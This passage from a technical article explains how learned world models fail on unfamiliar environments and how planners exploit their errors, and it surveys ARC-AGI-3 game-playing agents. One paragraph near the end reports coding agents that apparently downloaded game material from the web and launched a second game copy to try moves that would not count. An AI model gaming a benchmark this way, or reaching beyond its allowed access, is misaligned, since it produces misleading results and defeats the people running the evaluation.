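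The fourth premise is the hardest to meet because it covers every goal of a given depth, and no robot described here comes close to meeting it. The proof, however, needs only n specially constructed goals. Richens and colleagues tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee placed no limit on the error of the extracted model. The model's average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as goal depth increased. It is unknown whether this holds in environments of realistic size.

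*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe. For random agents, the result requires δ below ½, and the corridor bet shows why. An agent that chooses between the buttons by tossing a coin wins half the time, which is always at least half of what the best agent could achieve, yet its choices carry no information about the corridor.

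The theorem shows that the policy contains a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses it to imagine outcomes or compare plans, or that any part of the network could be run as a simulator. The model can also miss rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the error bound at depth 101 is 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the event could not happen. The theorem also does not favour building an explicit simulator over training a policy directly, since it implies that both lead to the same knowledge if training succeeds.

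It also concerns new goals in an environment the agent already knows. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together when the agent presses a switch. To reach any goal in that room, the agent needs to know only that the switch brings both light and warmth. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the warmth came from the lamp, which it didn't have to learn for its old goals.

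## Finding and limiting the simulator's errors on unseen cases

A world model learns from the transitions in its training data, so it has to extrapolate when it predicts anything else. Its predictions can be very wrong even when the rules of the environment stay the same and only the location changes.

### The same rules in another room

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this case in FourRooms, a grid world in which the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. If something blocks the cell ahead, the agent stays where it is. They trained two agents that use world models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, for 100,000 steps in one room. They then froze the weights and measured how well each model predicted the result of a single action in the other rooms. Their measure is the log generalisation gap:

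G = log₁₀(E / Ē_train)

The gap G is log₁₀(E/Ē_train), where E is the prediction error in the new case and Ē_train is the average error in the training room. If the training error is 0.001 and the new error is 0.1, G is 2. If the error doubles, G is 0.3. The ratio is necessary because Dyna-Q predicts observations and TD-MPC predicts latent states, so their raw errors have different units. But G doesn't show whether the predictions are still good enough to use. It is also 2 when the error rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, which may be harmless.

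The agents trained with three kinds of observation. The first gave the agent's global position and direction. The second gave its direction and the distances to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right. The third combined the two. Suppose the training room covers positions 0 to 12, and the agent stands at 5 with a wall three cells ahead. Mesbah and Wu's scaling maps the agent's position to −0.60 and the room's positions to the range −0.67 to −0.51. In an identical room 26 cells to the right, the same spot maps to −0.27, a value that never occurred in training. The scaled distance to the wall is 0.12 in both rooms, so the network gets a familiar input.

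Both agents predicted worse in the other rooms when they observed positions, especially in the rooms furthest outside the training range. When they observed distances, their errors stayed much more stable. The combined observation gave results in between, even though it included the same distances. This is probably because, in a single room, the position also determines where the walls are, so training doesn't discourage a network from relying on position.

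The four rooms differ in both layout and location, so Mesbah and Wu also varied each separately. Moving a room by 26 or 39 cells without changing its layout raised the errors of the agents that used positions. New obstacles in the original room also caused errors for these agents, which is unsurprising, since a position doesn't show where a new obstacle is.

Distances to the walls are close to a best case for observations, because moving a room doesn't change them. Camera images mix useful and irrelevant information, and training doesn't automatically separate the two. Mesbah and Wu trained simple classifiers to read the agent's direction from TD-MPC's latent states in the training room, and the classifiers did not always work in other rooms. Choosing the observations by hand also has a drawback, since distances to the walls don't tell an agent where it is in the building. The study measured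 one-step predictions, so it doesn't show how often an agent would fail to reach its goal.

### Unfamiliar gravity, lengths and strengths

Changing an environment parameter such as gravity changes what actions do. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) gave DreamerV3 the parameter's value as side information. In one test, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained some agents on the standard pole and others on 100 pole lengths from a limited range. A score of 1 matches an agent trained for the test case, and 0 matches random actions. These are the scores for agents that saw only images.

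| Training | Lengths inside the range | Lengths outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard length only | 0.677 | 0.059 |
| Varied lengths, value hidden | 1.000 | 0.169 |
| Varied lengths, value added to the observation | 1.000 | 0.210 |
| Varied lengths, value built into the world model and policy | 1.000 | 0.374 |

Varied training and knowledge of the parameter both helped, but even the best agent lost more than 60% of its score outside the range. The images of unfamiliar poles, rather than the physics of balancing, must have caused most of the loss, because agents that received numerical readings instead of images scored at least 0.987 outside the range, including the one trained on a single length. When Prasanna and colleagues had the models redraw a pole longer than any in training, the version with the value added to the observation drew the longest pole it had trained on, while the version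 with the value built in added some pixels to the top.

A harder test used a simulated two-legged walker with stronger or weaker joints than in training. With numerical readings as input, building the joint strength into the world model raised the score on these unseen strengths from 0.571 to 0.674. The score within the training range was 0.998, so perception was not the only problem.

An agent can often estimate the parameter itself. If a falling ball gains 0.5 metres per second in 0.05 seconds, gravity is about 10 metres per second squared. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained a network to do this without telling it which parameters exist. The network turns a window of recent observations and actions into a short list of numbers, z, and its loss is

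L = ‖o_(t+1) − f(o_t, a_t, z_t)‖²

where o is an observation, a is an action and f predicts the next observation. Because o_t and a_t don't reveal gravity, the loss falls when z does. DreamerV3's world model then receives z as an extra input. Since the agent relies on observations from the test trial, this meets only the weaker zero-shot condition.

In the Ball-in-Cup task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training, and from 0.98 to 4.9 and 14.7 to 19.6 in the test. The test also included string lengths outside the training range. All the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95 inside the training range and much lower outside it.

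| What the agent knows about gravity and the string | Numerical readings | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond varied training | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| The true values | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Its own estimate from recent steps | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Röder and colleagues correctly report gains of 88% and 96% over the agent without any information, but those gains start from very low scores. They suggest that agents given the true values overfit to the training range. On the walker with images, however, an agent given the true values scored 0.777 outside the range, slightly more than the 0.758 of the best agent that used its own estimate.

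They also changed one of the numbers in z and ran the world model forward. The imagined ball swung faster on a shorter string, which is physically plausible, but gravity and string length had changed together. The two can't be separated by the timing of a swing, because for small swings a ball on a 0.3-metre string has the same period as one on a 0.15-metre string under half the gravity. An estimate that mixes gravity and string length may predict well until they change in a combination that training didn't cover.

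### New tasks for the same robot arm

If only the task changes, a world model's predictions about a robot arm and the objects should remain useful. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this with MuZero, a DeepMind agent that searches for plans in a learned model. MuZero's model predicts only rewards, future value and good actions, so they trained one version to reconstruct the image as well. They used Meta-World's ML-45 test, in which an agent controlling a simulated robot arm trains on 45 tasks and then attempts new ones. The table gives success rates for agents working from camera images.

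| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks | New tasks after 10 million further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no planning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Planning helped on new tasks, but success still fell from about 75% on the training tasks to about 18% on the new ones. Reconstruction made almost no difference there, although it raised the average score on new levels of the Procgen games from 0.50 to 0.57. Two other ways of making the model predict more than rewards raised that score to 0.63 and 0.64. Anand and colleagues tested one method with different numbers of training levels, and it helped only when there were at least 100.

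Part of the fall on ML-45 probably comes from a lack of side information. The agent wasn't told what the new task was and had to guess it from the scene, and even a perfect simulator of the arm can't supply a missing goal. DINO-WM avoids this problem because it is given a picture of the goal. Anand and colleagues add that the model's data came from an agent pursuing the training tasks, so it may have been inaccurate elsewhere, and that a 15-frame memory left little room to work out the task. These agents are five years old, and the results are mainly useful for showing that good predictions within the training tasks are not enough for new ones.

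### Accurate predictions without the physical law

A model that had learned a physical law could predict motion at any speed. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall. Given the first three frames, the model generated the rest, and a program measured the balls' velocities. For balls at constant speed, a model with 310 million weights trained on 3 million videos had a velocity error of 0.012 within the training range of sizes and speeds. The measurement itself has an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427.

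More training data did not steadily reduce the errors outside the training range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training video. If the training videos show fast balls rolling in both directions, the model may make a slow ball reverse direction. If they show red balls and blue squares, it may turn a red square into a ball. When features conflicted, colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape.

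The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained four of eight object types, and Kang and colleagues kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. The share of generated videos that people judged physically implausible fell from 67% to 10% as the training data grew from 600,000 videos to 6 million. The number of combinations in training also grew, from 6 to 60, so the result doesn't show which increase mattered more. These were small models trained only on simple shapes. Fewer real scenes fall outside the training range of a generator trained on web video.

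Near-perfect prediction doesn't show that a model has learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

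A model can predict planets' orbits without knowing about forces, by fitting an ellipse to each planet's path and continuing it. Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the board game Othello. They trained a model to predict moves and then to draw the board. It often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the board it drew still allowed the right legal moves. Training had only required the model to distinguish boards that allow different moves, so it lost details needed for new tasks, such as saying who has more pieces.

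Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) reply that Vafa and colleagues' set-up prevented the transformer from learning the law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the initial vectors didn't encode which bins were close together. The network's representation of position was still poor after training, and it can't compute a force without the distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could use.

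Two positions are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose the sun is at (0, 0) and the planet is at (1, 0), having been at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of 0.2 earlier. In units where the acceleration at distance 1 is 1, the pull towards the sun contributes (−0.04, 0). The formula then gives the planet's next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. When the network had only two past positions, its internal signals encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, they encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998).

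The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents the force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that computes forces would cope better with truly unfamiliar situations. Their evidence is about what the network represents, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a model behaves on a new task, and warn that a network can contain information it doesn't use. Limiting the network to two positions works because physicists already know that two are enough.

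*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators reproduce regularities such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but don't enforce physical laws. It suggests combining them with physics engines or building in explicit physical knowledge. Tests such as *WorldModelBench* (2025) give a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, so a video in which a cup floats and passes through a table gets three out of five. A high score can still mislead, since an apple may fall in a video simply because the prompt told the model to make it fall, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out.

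### How small errors ruin a plan

An imagined rollout uses each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. If each step is right 98% of the time and one mistake spoils the rest, a 5-step rollout is entirely correct 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time and a 30-step rollout 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the time. If an unfamiliar environment reduces the accuracy to 90% per step, these probabilities fall to 59% and 4%.

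This calculation treats each step as right or wrong. More often, the model makes a small error at each step, and the dynamics then enlarge or shrink it. If each step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by g, the error after t steps is

ε × (gᵗ − 1) / (g − 1)

If the model adds an error of ε = 0.01 at each step and the existing error is multiplied by g = 1.1, the total error is 0.06 after 5 steps and 1.64 after 30. With g = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1. Predictions about a ball settling into a bowl can therefore stay accurate for much longer than predictions about a pole tipping over.

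Liu and colleagues saw errors grow this way when they gave a network 50 positions from a planet's orbit and had it generate the next 50. The early errors were small, but they grew so fast that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They greatly reduced the problem by adding random noise to the input positions in training while leaving the correct answers unchanged, so that the network learned to recover from small deviations. A moderate amount of noise worked best, since too much hides the orbit.

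Planning adds a separate problem, because the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted score, which is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 10 points, and the model's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest error averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen plan will appear to be worth about 15 points. With 1,000 plans, the highest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations. A more thorough search therefore tends to choose a plan whose score is more overestimated, although this does no harm here because the plans are equally good.

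This overestimate leads to model exploitation when some plans reach unfamiliar situations, where the model's errors are larger. Suppose 50 plans stay in familiar situations and are worth 10 points each, while another 50 lead into unfamiliar ones and are worth 5. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar plans and 4 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest of 50 errors averages 2.25 standard deviations, so the best familiar plan appears to be worth about 11.1 and the best unfamiliar one about 14. The planner will usually pick an unfamiliar plan and get 5. The cross-entropy method, which samples new plans near the best ones so far, then concentrates its search where the model is most wrong. Similar plans usually share errors, which reduces the effect, but an error shared by a group of bad plans is also easier for the search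 to find.

### Which remedies detect an unseen case

Developers have several ways to keep these errors from doing harm, but most of them don't reveal that a case is unfamiliar.

| Remedy | Does it detect an unseen case? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | No | The agent can't foresee later consequences |
| Frequent replanning | No | More computation, and real mistakes may be permanent |
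| Penalty from an ensemble | Sometimes, before acting | Several models to train, and missed opportunities |
| Surprise detection | Often, but only after acting | At least one real step, and false alarms |
| More varied training data | No, but fewer cases are unseen | Collecting or simulating the data |

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the agent's policy on many short rollouts instead of a few long ones. Each rollout starts from a state the agent visited in the real environment and ends after a few steps, so errors have little time to grow. But a 5-step rollout can't reach a kettle that is 12 steps away, so the agent has to rely on a critic's estimate of how good the last state is. A critic trained on old tasks may have no useful estimate for a new one.

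Frequent replanning also stops errors from growing, because each new plan starts from a real observation. It can work even when the model is consistently wrong. In the earlier cart example, the model predicted a movement of 0.8 per unit of action, but the cart moved only 0.6 on carpet. If the carpet continues, each new plan covers three quarters of the remaining distance. Starting 2.5 from the goal, the cart is 0.63 away after one more action, 0.16 after two and 0.04 after three. But if a new environment reversed the controls, each plan would move the cart the intended distance in the wrong direction, doubling its distance from the goal every time. The agent would keep making confident plans, because the replanning loop doesn't compare earlier predictions with the results.

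### Penalising what the models disagree about

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where the data is scarce. Suppose five models of the cart estimate that it moves 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 for each unit of action. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.03 for an action of 1 and 0.28 for an action of 10, which is far outside the data.

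MOPO, a method from 2020 for training on recordings alone, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u is the ensemble's uncertainty about the next state and reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. MOPO computes u from the uncertainty that the models predict, while other methods use the disagreement between the models. In the example with 100 plans, suppose u equals the true standard deviation of the errors. With λ = 1, the best unfamiliar plan scores about 10 and the best familiar one 10.6, so the planner still often chooses wrongly. With λ = 2, the scores are 6 and 10.1, and the planner nearly always chooses a familiar plan.

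The same penalty also rejects good new options. If an unfamiliar plan's true value were 14, its penalized score would average 14 − 8 = 6, and the agent would never try it. This caution makes sense for a robot that could break something, but it hinders an agent that has to explore a new game. Such an agent may do better with a bonus for uncertainty, as in the UCB rule for bandits.

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the cart's motor can never move it more than 2 in one step. None of the five models has data that shows this limit, so they all predict between 7.6 and 8.4 for an action of 10. The error is about 6, more than 20 times the spread. If the observation doesn't show the carpet, the models receive the same input as before and agree just as closely. An ensemble can detect an unseen case in advance only if the input contains something unfamiliar, and even then agreement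 is weak evidence that the predictions are right.

### Noticing when predictions fail

Surprise detection compares each prediction with what then happens. Mesbah and Wu propose using a world model's prediction errors as a sign that the environment has changed, an idea they trace to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025). In the cart example, the model predicted a position of 2.0, but the cart stopped at 1.5. If the model's errors on the usual floor have a standard deviation of 0.1, this error is five standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance. Unlike an ensemble, this test detects the change even though nothing in the input showed the carpet.

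An alarm with a fixed threshold of three standard deviations goes off by mistake in about 0.3% of ordinary steps, yet it would rarely detect a smoother carpet that shortens each move by only 0.1. Averaging the errors over 25 steps reduces their standard deviation to 0.02, so the same change stands out by five standard deviations, but by then the agent has acted on a wrong model for 25 steps.

An event can be hard to predict and still be familiar, so randomness needs separate treatment. If a model predicts probabilities, surprise can be measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If a zombie moves left or right with equal probability, either move has a surprise of 0.69, and the agent can treat either as normal. If the model gave a probability of 0.001 to the zombie vanishing, that event has a surprise of 6.9. Dreamer's world model computes something similar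 during training. It predicts a distribution over the next latent state, revises it after receiving the image, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

An alarm shows that the model is wrong but not how to correct it. The agent might collect more data, switch to a cautious policy or ask a person for help. An agent whose simulator is a program can also rerun recorded steps to look for the faulty rule. Mesbah and Wu distinguish three situations after a change, in which the old knowledge may still apply, it may need a small adjustment, or the agent may have to learn new rules. They leave for future work how to identify the situation using only the errors.

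Detecting a new task requires comparing the predicted reward with the real one, which is possible only if the agent receives a reward during the test. Disagreement and surprise about the next state are not enough. When the robot arm in ML-45 meets a task outside its training, the arm and the objects respond exactly as before, so every prediction about them can be right while the agent pursues the wrong goal.

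### Making fewer cases unseen

More varied training data reduces the simulator's errors. In Prasanna and colleagues' pole experiment, varying the pole's length during training raised agents to a full score on lengths inside the training range, but scores outside it stayed low. Variation therefore helps most when the developer can guess the range of future cases, and covering that range can be expensive. Simulated gravity is easy to vary, but a company can't easily build a hundred versions of a robot.

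Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, replace some of the missing data with calculation. They take a recorded transition and estimate what would have happened if the parameter c had been slightly different:

new next state = recorded next state + (slope of the next state with respect to c) × (change in c)

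They adjust the reward in the same way. Suppose a push moves a cart of mass m by 1/m, and the recording has m = 1, so the cart moved by 1. The slope with respect to m is −1/m², which is −1 at m = 1.

| Mass | Estimated movement | True movement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Doubling the distance from the recorded mass, from 0.1 to 0.2, nearly quadruples the error. Chapman and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics are smooth enough, the error in the agent's estimates of future reward is at most proportional to the square of this distance. They report results comparable to training on varied environments. The method requires knowing how the dynamics depend on the parameter, and the agent has to observe the parameter's value. It suits a robot whose equations are known and whose load varies a little, but it can't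 prepare an agent for a type of object that the equations leave out.

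## Combining the two routes in unfamiliar games

When nobody can supply the equations of a new environment, an agent can try to write them itself and correct them as it acts. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are a good test of this ability because they come without stated rules or goals. A large language model can adapt to a game through its context, and it can also write a simulator of the game as a program and test plans in it. Several of the strongest agents of 2026 do both, but their results meet only the weaker zero-shot condition.

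### How the games are scored

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 and keeps the other 110 hidden in two sets of 55. It uses one, the semi-private set, to test AI companies' models. Those models run on the companies' own computers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The other, fully private set is for a competition. Each game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 levels in total.

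ARC Prize's scoring rules count only inputs that act on the game as actions, not reasoning or running code. An agent that can predict the result of an action therefore does better than one that has to try it.

The score for a level compares a_l, the number of actions the agent took on level l, with h_l, the number taken by the median person among those who finished it:

S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

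The score for a game with n levels, of which the agent completed the first k, weights each level by its number:

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S_1 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + … + n) )

Levels that the agent didn't finish score zero, and the final score is the average over all games. Suppose a game had three levels. On the first, the person needed 10 actions and the agent 20, so S_1 = 0.25. On the second, the person needed 30 and the agent 24, which gives (30/24)² = 1.56, but the formula caps this at 1.15. The agent never finished the third. Its score for the game is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1.15 + 0) / 6 = 42.5%, below the limit of (1 + 2) / 6 = 50% for completing two levels.

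Squaring penalizes wasted actions heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The Foundation's official tests stop an agent after five times the human count, at which point it could score at most 4%.

The scoring rules have changed once. At first, the Foundation compared agents with the second-best person and gave no credit above 100% for a level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky human run could set the standard for a level, and that one slow level could spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game.

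A typical person scores well below 100%. The Foundation had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Three ways of misunderstanding a game

When the Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports that two newer models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. To find out why the models scored so low, the Foundation reviewed 160 runs, including the models' reasoning. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked their findings.

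The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In a game called cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 noticed the turning by its fourth action and the painting by its sixth, but never combined them to copy the target.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout, and used its actions to test ideas from Breakout. In the Bayesian account, it behaved like a predictor that considers only the tasks it was trained on.

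The third failure was winning a level for the wrong reason. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleports the active character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Like the agents in CoinRun, it had no reason to doubt its rule after its earlier success.

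The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, it noticed that movements were mirrored but kept comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because it didn't show its reasoning in the standard test, so the Foundation had to run it again in a different mode.

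### What the agent still remembers

OpenAI found that some of this confusion came from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. After every action, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history can hold about 42 frames, while the human baseline for the longest public level is 578 actions.

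OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. In compaction, the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The weights were the same in both tests, so the gain came from what the context contained. The oldest messages are worth keeping because they record the early exploration, as Zighem and Vie pointed out for other agents. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

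The result started an argument about what the test should measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. But a harness that discards reasoning disadvantages a model trained to rely on that reasoning. ARC Prize later began to publish both kinds of score.

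A summary can lose a detail that matters later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing every frame, action and result to a file, which the agent searches with code. This raised coding agents' scores on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points. The table shows how GPT-5.5's score depended on the tools it had for using the file.

| What the agent can do | Score on the public games |
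|---|---|
| All tools, but no complete record | 24.0% |
| Read the record | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs on it | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

The record helped little until the agent could analyse it with programs. The amount of text in the context mattered much less. When Fox and colleagues cut the context from 244,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 64,000, the agent with the record scored 44.3%, slightly higher than before, while the agent without the record did worse.

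The record helped most in games where a single frame doesn't show enough. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. Without being told to, the agent wrote a program that predicted how both blocks would move and used it to find routes of more than 50 actions. The agent scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the record.

### A simulator written as a program

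Other researchers instruct the agent to write such a program. An earlier system, WorldCoder, had a language model build a Python simulator from its experience, revise the simulator whenever a prediction didn't match a recorded transition, and plan with it. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, applied this idea to the games. A single coding agent plays each game as follows.

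1. Take some actions and record every frame.
2. Write a Python program that reconstructs the state of the game, predicts the next state for each action, and draws the resulting frame.
3. Replay all the recorded actions in the program and compare its frames with the real ones, cell by cell. Correct the program until they match.
4. Simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules, and repeat the check.
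5. Search in the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
6. Carry out the plan one action at a time. After each action, compare the real frame with the predicted one, and go back to step 3 if they differ.

Suppose a character stands in column 3 of a corridor and the agent presses "right" three times. The recorded positions are 4, 5 and 5. A program that adds 1 to the column each time predicts 4, 5 and 6, so the replay fails on the third action. Column 6 contains a grey cell, so the agent can correct the program by adding either a rule that the character can't go beyond column 5 or a rule that it can't enter a grey cell. Both versions pass the replay because both predict 4, 5 and 5. In a later level where the grey cell is in column 9, only the second rule still holds. Step 4 is meant to steer the agent towards rules of the second kind.

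A rule in a program can also hold far outside the data. The neural world models in the FourRooms experiment predicted less accurately when the room moved, but "add 1 to the column" works the same in column 50 as in column 5. The program needs only a few observations because the language model already encodes which rules are plausible in a game with walls and movable objects. If none of the rules it proposes is right, the program can be as wrong as any other simulator.

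The comparison in step 6 is a form of surprise detection. It needs no threshold because the games are deterministic, so a single wrong cell proves that the program is wrong. It also limits the damage from model exploitation, since a plan that depends on a false prediction stops at the first action whose result contradicts it.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and scored 41.3%. The agent played each game only once, and results varied a lot. On FT09, the game with patterned tiles, it scored 100% with GPT-5.4 and 57.8% with GPT-5.5.

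An agent that can run programs can also look for ways around the rules. In early versions of Rodionov's set-up, one agent appears to have downloaded material about the game dc22 from the web. Another appears to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try actions that would not count. Rodionov discarded these results, removed the names of the games and the benchmark from everything the agent could read, and cut off its internet access.

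### Which parts of the agent matter

In July, Rodionov tested the parts of the agent separately in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The first of four variants only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a simulator as a program. The third received regular instructions to simplify the program. The fourth added the replay checks, along with templates for the program and tools for finding mismatches. All four could run Python, so the first could still write short programs.

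The table shows two models' scores on the 25 public games at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Model and effort | Text notes | With simulator | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
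| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The full version scored highest in every row, but its lead over the next best was 0.6 to 6.8 points. A better model or more effort usually made a bigger difference. The average score across the four variants rises from 34 to 48, 59 and 73 down the table.

Requiring a simulator without the replay checks made GPT-5.5 worse at both effort levels. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the program took effort away from solving the game. Simplification helped in three of the four settings and hurt in the weakest, perhaps because GPT-5.4 was rewriting its program before it had a sound theory of the game. The last variant added templates and tools along with the replay checks, so its gain may not come from the checks. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, that variant also used more than three times as much computation as keeping text notes did.

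Each score comes from a single run per game, and a run can go very badly. In a batch that Rodionov excluded because a computer restarted, the full version spent 1,008 actions on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61, which earns less than 0.4% for the level. A later version, which prompted the agent to look for missed clues whenever it failed after many actions, scored 82.0 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, up from 74.8, although Rodionov had also made the game software faster.

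Rodionov then repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and a slightly updated harness. At extra high effort, the full version completed all 183 public levels and scored 99.0, while the version with text notes left five levels unsolved and scored 92.3. At maximum effort, the version with text notes also completed every level. It scored 96.0, against 98.8 for the full version, and used less than a third of the computation. It took 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135.

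A required simulator therefore seems to make up for a weakness that the stronger model doesn't have. It is harder to tell what GPT-5.6 Sol does instead, but it may write temporary programs when needed or keep track of the game in its reasoning.

### Carrying rules to the next level

Each new level changes the layout, and often the objects and the way to win. An agent has to decide which of its findings apply to the whole game and which applied only to the previous level. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) studied these decisions in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* by examining the files that coding agents wrote. The researchers followed 4,786 programs over 689 level changes, in seven runs with different models and instructions.

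The agents abandoned 74% of the programs they had written before a change of level. Most of these programs contained details of the old level. In the game sp80, for example, the simulator for level 5 assumed a 19-by-19 board, but level 6 had a different one. The agents usually kept the general rules by rewriting them in a new program. When one agent rewrote its simulator for the game su15, it kept the five functions that described the rules and replaced the four that described the level.

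The most damaging mistake was reusing a number that was right on one level but wrong on the next. The agents fixed this by making the number an input that the program had to receive separately for each level. This separates rules from environment parameters, as the DreamerV3 agents did when they received a pole's length as side information.

The agents did not repair their written notes in this way. They added corrections but never deleted the earlier claims, so the notes came to contradict themselves, and the agents had to go back to the recorded frames to find out which claim was right. One of the runs still scored 99.95%, so an agent can succeed with contradictory notes when the full record is available. Wu and colleagues did not design the seven runs as a controlled comparison and do not attribute the differences between them to any one cause.

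### Why public scores don't predict private ones

By late 2026, several agents had scored between 95% and 100% on the public games, but these scores are not comparable with scores on the semi-private set.

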